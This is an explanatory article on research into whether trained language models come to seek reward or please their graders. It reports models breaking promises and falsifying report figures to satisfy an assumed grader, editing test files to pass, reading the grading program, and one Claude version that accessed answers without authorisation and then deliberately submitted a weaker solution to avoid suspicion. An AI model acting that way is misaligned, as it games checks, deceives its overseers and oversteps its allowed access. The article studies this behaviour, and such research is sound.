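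The average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the opposing party was the users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If the rise came only from later checkpoints being better at absorbing and using what they read, those gaps should have grown too, unless the model had no preference among those parties. The researchers examined several further explanations, such as longer reasoning giving the model more chances to remember the documents, and concluded that none accounted for the rise.

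The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises. But it was smaller on tasks with ethical dilemmas and on more realistic programming exercises, and for some pairs of parties it may not have happened at all. Models recalled the documents less often in some settings than in others, which could explain part of the difference. The later checkpoints may also have been more inclined to think about graders only in tasks that resembled their training.

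Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The model then had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a programming task.

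| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing (%) | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The researchers usually compare odds instead of percentages, because a rate close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second for the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high for the late one.

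The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87 per cent before it had read any of the documents, so most of the gap comes from the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty and largely stopped breaking its promise. That copy also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished, so its good behaviour was another case of siding with the grader against the developer. Someone who saw only that copy might have taken it for an unusually honest model. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because any discussion of honesty made the model think about it more.

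In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership regards breaking a commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an unfinished program, made the promise, and used the forbidden tool anyway. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it isn't typical. But the numerical results are supported by a second test, in which the model had to falsify figures in a report to avoid bad consequences. Its beliefs about the grader again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

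The researchers also looked for reward-seeking without implanting any beliefs. In tests designed to bring it out, an early and a late checkpoint mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model aimed at the grader without mentioning it. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

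The o3 checkpoints came from before safety training, so they can't show how the released o3 would have behaved. But gpt-oss-120b, a public model, also leans towards the grader. Safety training might remove this tendency, or it might teach the model that graders currently reward honesty. There is some reason to worry about the second possibility, because Schoen and colleagues found in an earlier study that training against deception carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders.

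The grader gap also can't separate seeking reward as an end from seeking it as a means, since a schemer that pleases its grader to avoid retraining would side with the grader in both copies. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that people first reading o3's reasoning from late in the run often called the model "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and found it less worrying for that reason. A model that wants only a good score on its current task has no reason to plan beyond that task. The reasoning may support that interpretation, but the grader gap can't confirm it.

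### Models that had learned to edit their tests

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on two models known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train them on programming tasks with unit tests. The training rewarded any program that passed, and both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap in these models and in the original models, using short Python problems and the choice between comprehensions and loops.

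In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the one that edited tests. The documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why the model gave more weight to a grader's preferences about how lists are written. In learning to cheat, the model had apparently learned to please graders more generally.

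The other model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, moved only from 2 to 15 points. On the promise-keeping task, its gaps were sometimes smaller after the training or even favoured the other party, though these estimates were very uncertain. Redwood had already reported that gpt-oss-120b picked up cheating faster than Kimi and reasoned more openly about reward, so the two assessments agree. But Kimi's smaller change may also be because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, not Moonshot's.

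EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found a similar difference between model families. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and found it harder than expected to get models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. It suspects that the choice of model was the reason. When it trained models directly on examples of cheating, OpenAI's open models carried the cheating over to new problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did. The same reward may therefore make one model a reward-seeker while another learns only a few narrow exploits or none.

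### No effect in Olmo 3

The rise across the o3 checkpoints comes from a single training run, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement because OpenAI hasn't released those checkpoints. Outsiders can instead test Olmo 3, an open model. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement describes the release of the model's training data and every stage of its development, as well as the finished model. On 4 December 2026, vigji reported applying the belief method to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and finding that the effect did not replicate.

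The two studies differ in several ways that could have affected their results. The o3 checkpoints came from different points within a run and had received no safety training. Olmo 3 had learned from example answers and from people's preferences between answers before its run began, which may have given it firmer habits of doing what users want. OpenAI's run was also part of developing a leading commercial model. Apollo Research's theory might suggest that reward-seeking grows with the amount and variety of reinforcement learning. If so, a smaller or narrower run might not produce enough reward-seeking to measure.

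The difference in how the models were trained on the documents is a less promising explanation. Højmark and colleagues changed all the weights of the o3 checkpoints, whereas vigji published *adapters*, small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. But Højmark and colleagues also found large gaps when they used adapters on gpt-oss-120b.

Olmo does seem able to learn such things. An Olmo model became one of the most misaligned in the open experiments on exploiting tests. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute also compared Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Olmo 3.1 said about twice as often that it might be in a test. This shows that this kind of training can make an Olmo model think more about how people are evaluating it,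 although being aware of a test is not the same as doing what the grader rewards.

vigji's result could still mean only that the documents didn't take hold. A good way to find out would be to train an Olmo model to please its grader and see whether the same documents reveal it. Until someone does, the Olmo result is weak evidence that Olmo 3 isn't a reward-seeker. It is better evidence against a general rule that any reinforcement learning on checkable answers will produce a large grader gap. The largest gaps so far all come from OpenAI's models, and the o3 result should be read as a finding about one run.

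### Grader awareness inside Claude

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) describes early versions of the model that guessed what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. A monitor of the network's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

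According to the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained *linear probes*, simple calculations that estimate from a network's internal activity whether it represents some fact. The probes showed that the model distinguished between training tasks that were easy to exploit and ones that weren't. Both this distinction and the model's unspoken reasoning about graders became sharper during training. Most of this awareness seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but in some cases the model appeared to act deliberately to satisfy a grader it assumed was there.

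Anthropic then used *steering*, which means adding or removing a pattern of activity while the network runs, to test whether the awareness had any effect. Suppressing the pattern for grader awareness changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. If thinking about graders raises the reward, training will tend to strengthen that thinking, as Mallen and Shlegeris described.

The behaviour that changed was mostly trivial, though. Steering reduced some habits of style and presentation that graders encouraged, but Anthropic saw no serious increase in bad behaviour when it suppressed the model's awareness of graders. Such an increase would be expected if the model had been behaving well only because it thought it was being graded. The patterns were also less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training tasks. Anthropic could change some of the same coding habits by making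 the tasks look more like ordinary use, which reduced grader awareness only modestly at most, so those habits also had other causes.

These results concern awareness of graders, and Højmark and colleagues note that they don't measure reward-seeking directly. Their advantage over the o3 experiment is that Anthropic could interfere with the model's own thoughts about graders instead of giving it new beliefs. In the o3 experiment, training on thousands of documents might have changed the model in ways unrelated to the beliefs, and the researchers didn't broadly compare the models before and after.

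One case in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview fits none of the simple descriptions of what rewarded systems learn. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution than it could have because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The goal of maximising its score on that task would explain this only if the model expected a penalty for cheating, while the goal of influencing what its overseers believed would explain it with or without an expected penalty.

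### Whether any of these systems is a reward optimiser

Turner's published test for a reward optimiser is much stricter than the definition of reward-seeking, because it requires the system to prefer reward to the task and to try to influence the reward signal.

The late o3 checkpoint's 87 per cent is not comparable to his threshold of 70 per cent, because the checkpoint faced a different choice. It could both finish the task and get the reward by being dishonest and breaking the promise. In the experiments on coding style, the model solved the same problem whichever quotation marks it used. The model that answered 4 did give up the task for a reward, but that is one transcript, and the model did nothing to the grader.

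| Turner's condition | Late o3 checkpoint | gpt-oss-120b after learning to edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers reward without the task more than 70% of the time | Not tested, since finishing the task also earned the reward | Edited tests instead of solving problems, but nobody offered it the explicit choice |
| Does so in varied settings | Tests mostly used short programming tasks | Tests used programming tasks only |
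| Learned this from standard training | Reinforcement learning, followed by documents about graders | Reinforcement learning on tasks that it could pass by editing test files |
| Tries to influence the reward signal | Some checkpoints looked for the grading program and read it | Yes, if the files it edited determined its reward |

The model that learned to edit its tests comes closer. It interfered with its own grader because reinforcement learning had rewarded doing so. But it may have learned to make tests pass by any available means, without pursuing reward. To test this, researchers could use the belief method to teach it that the training program ignores the test files and scores something else. If it kept editing the files, the edits would look like a habit. If it switched to whatever now determined the score, reward would be the better explanation, although it might still be pursuing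 reward only as a means to something else.

These experiments have therefore not refuted Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser, partly because few of them tested it. But there is some evidence against reading his 2022 essay as a claim that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to reward. At least one long training run produced a model that would keep or break a promise depending on what it predicted its grader would reward, and this tendency had been much weaker earlier in the run.

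Turner also published a second, stronger prediction about where such a preference would come from. Language models are trained on many stories and articles in which clever AI systems pursue reward whatever the consequences, and a model that classifies itself as a clever AI system might imitate them. To show that reinforcement learning alone caused the preference, researchers would have to find it in a model trained on no text about AI, reliably remove the stereotype's influence in some other way, or trace the preference to reinforcement learning itself. The belief method is poorly suited to this because it works by giving a model thousands more documents about what graders reward.
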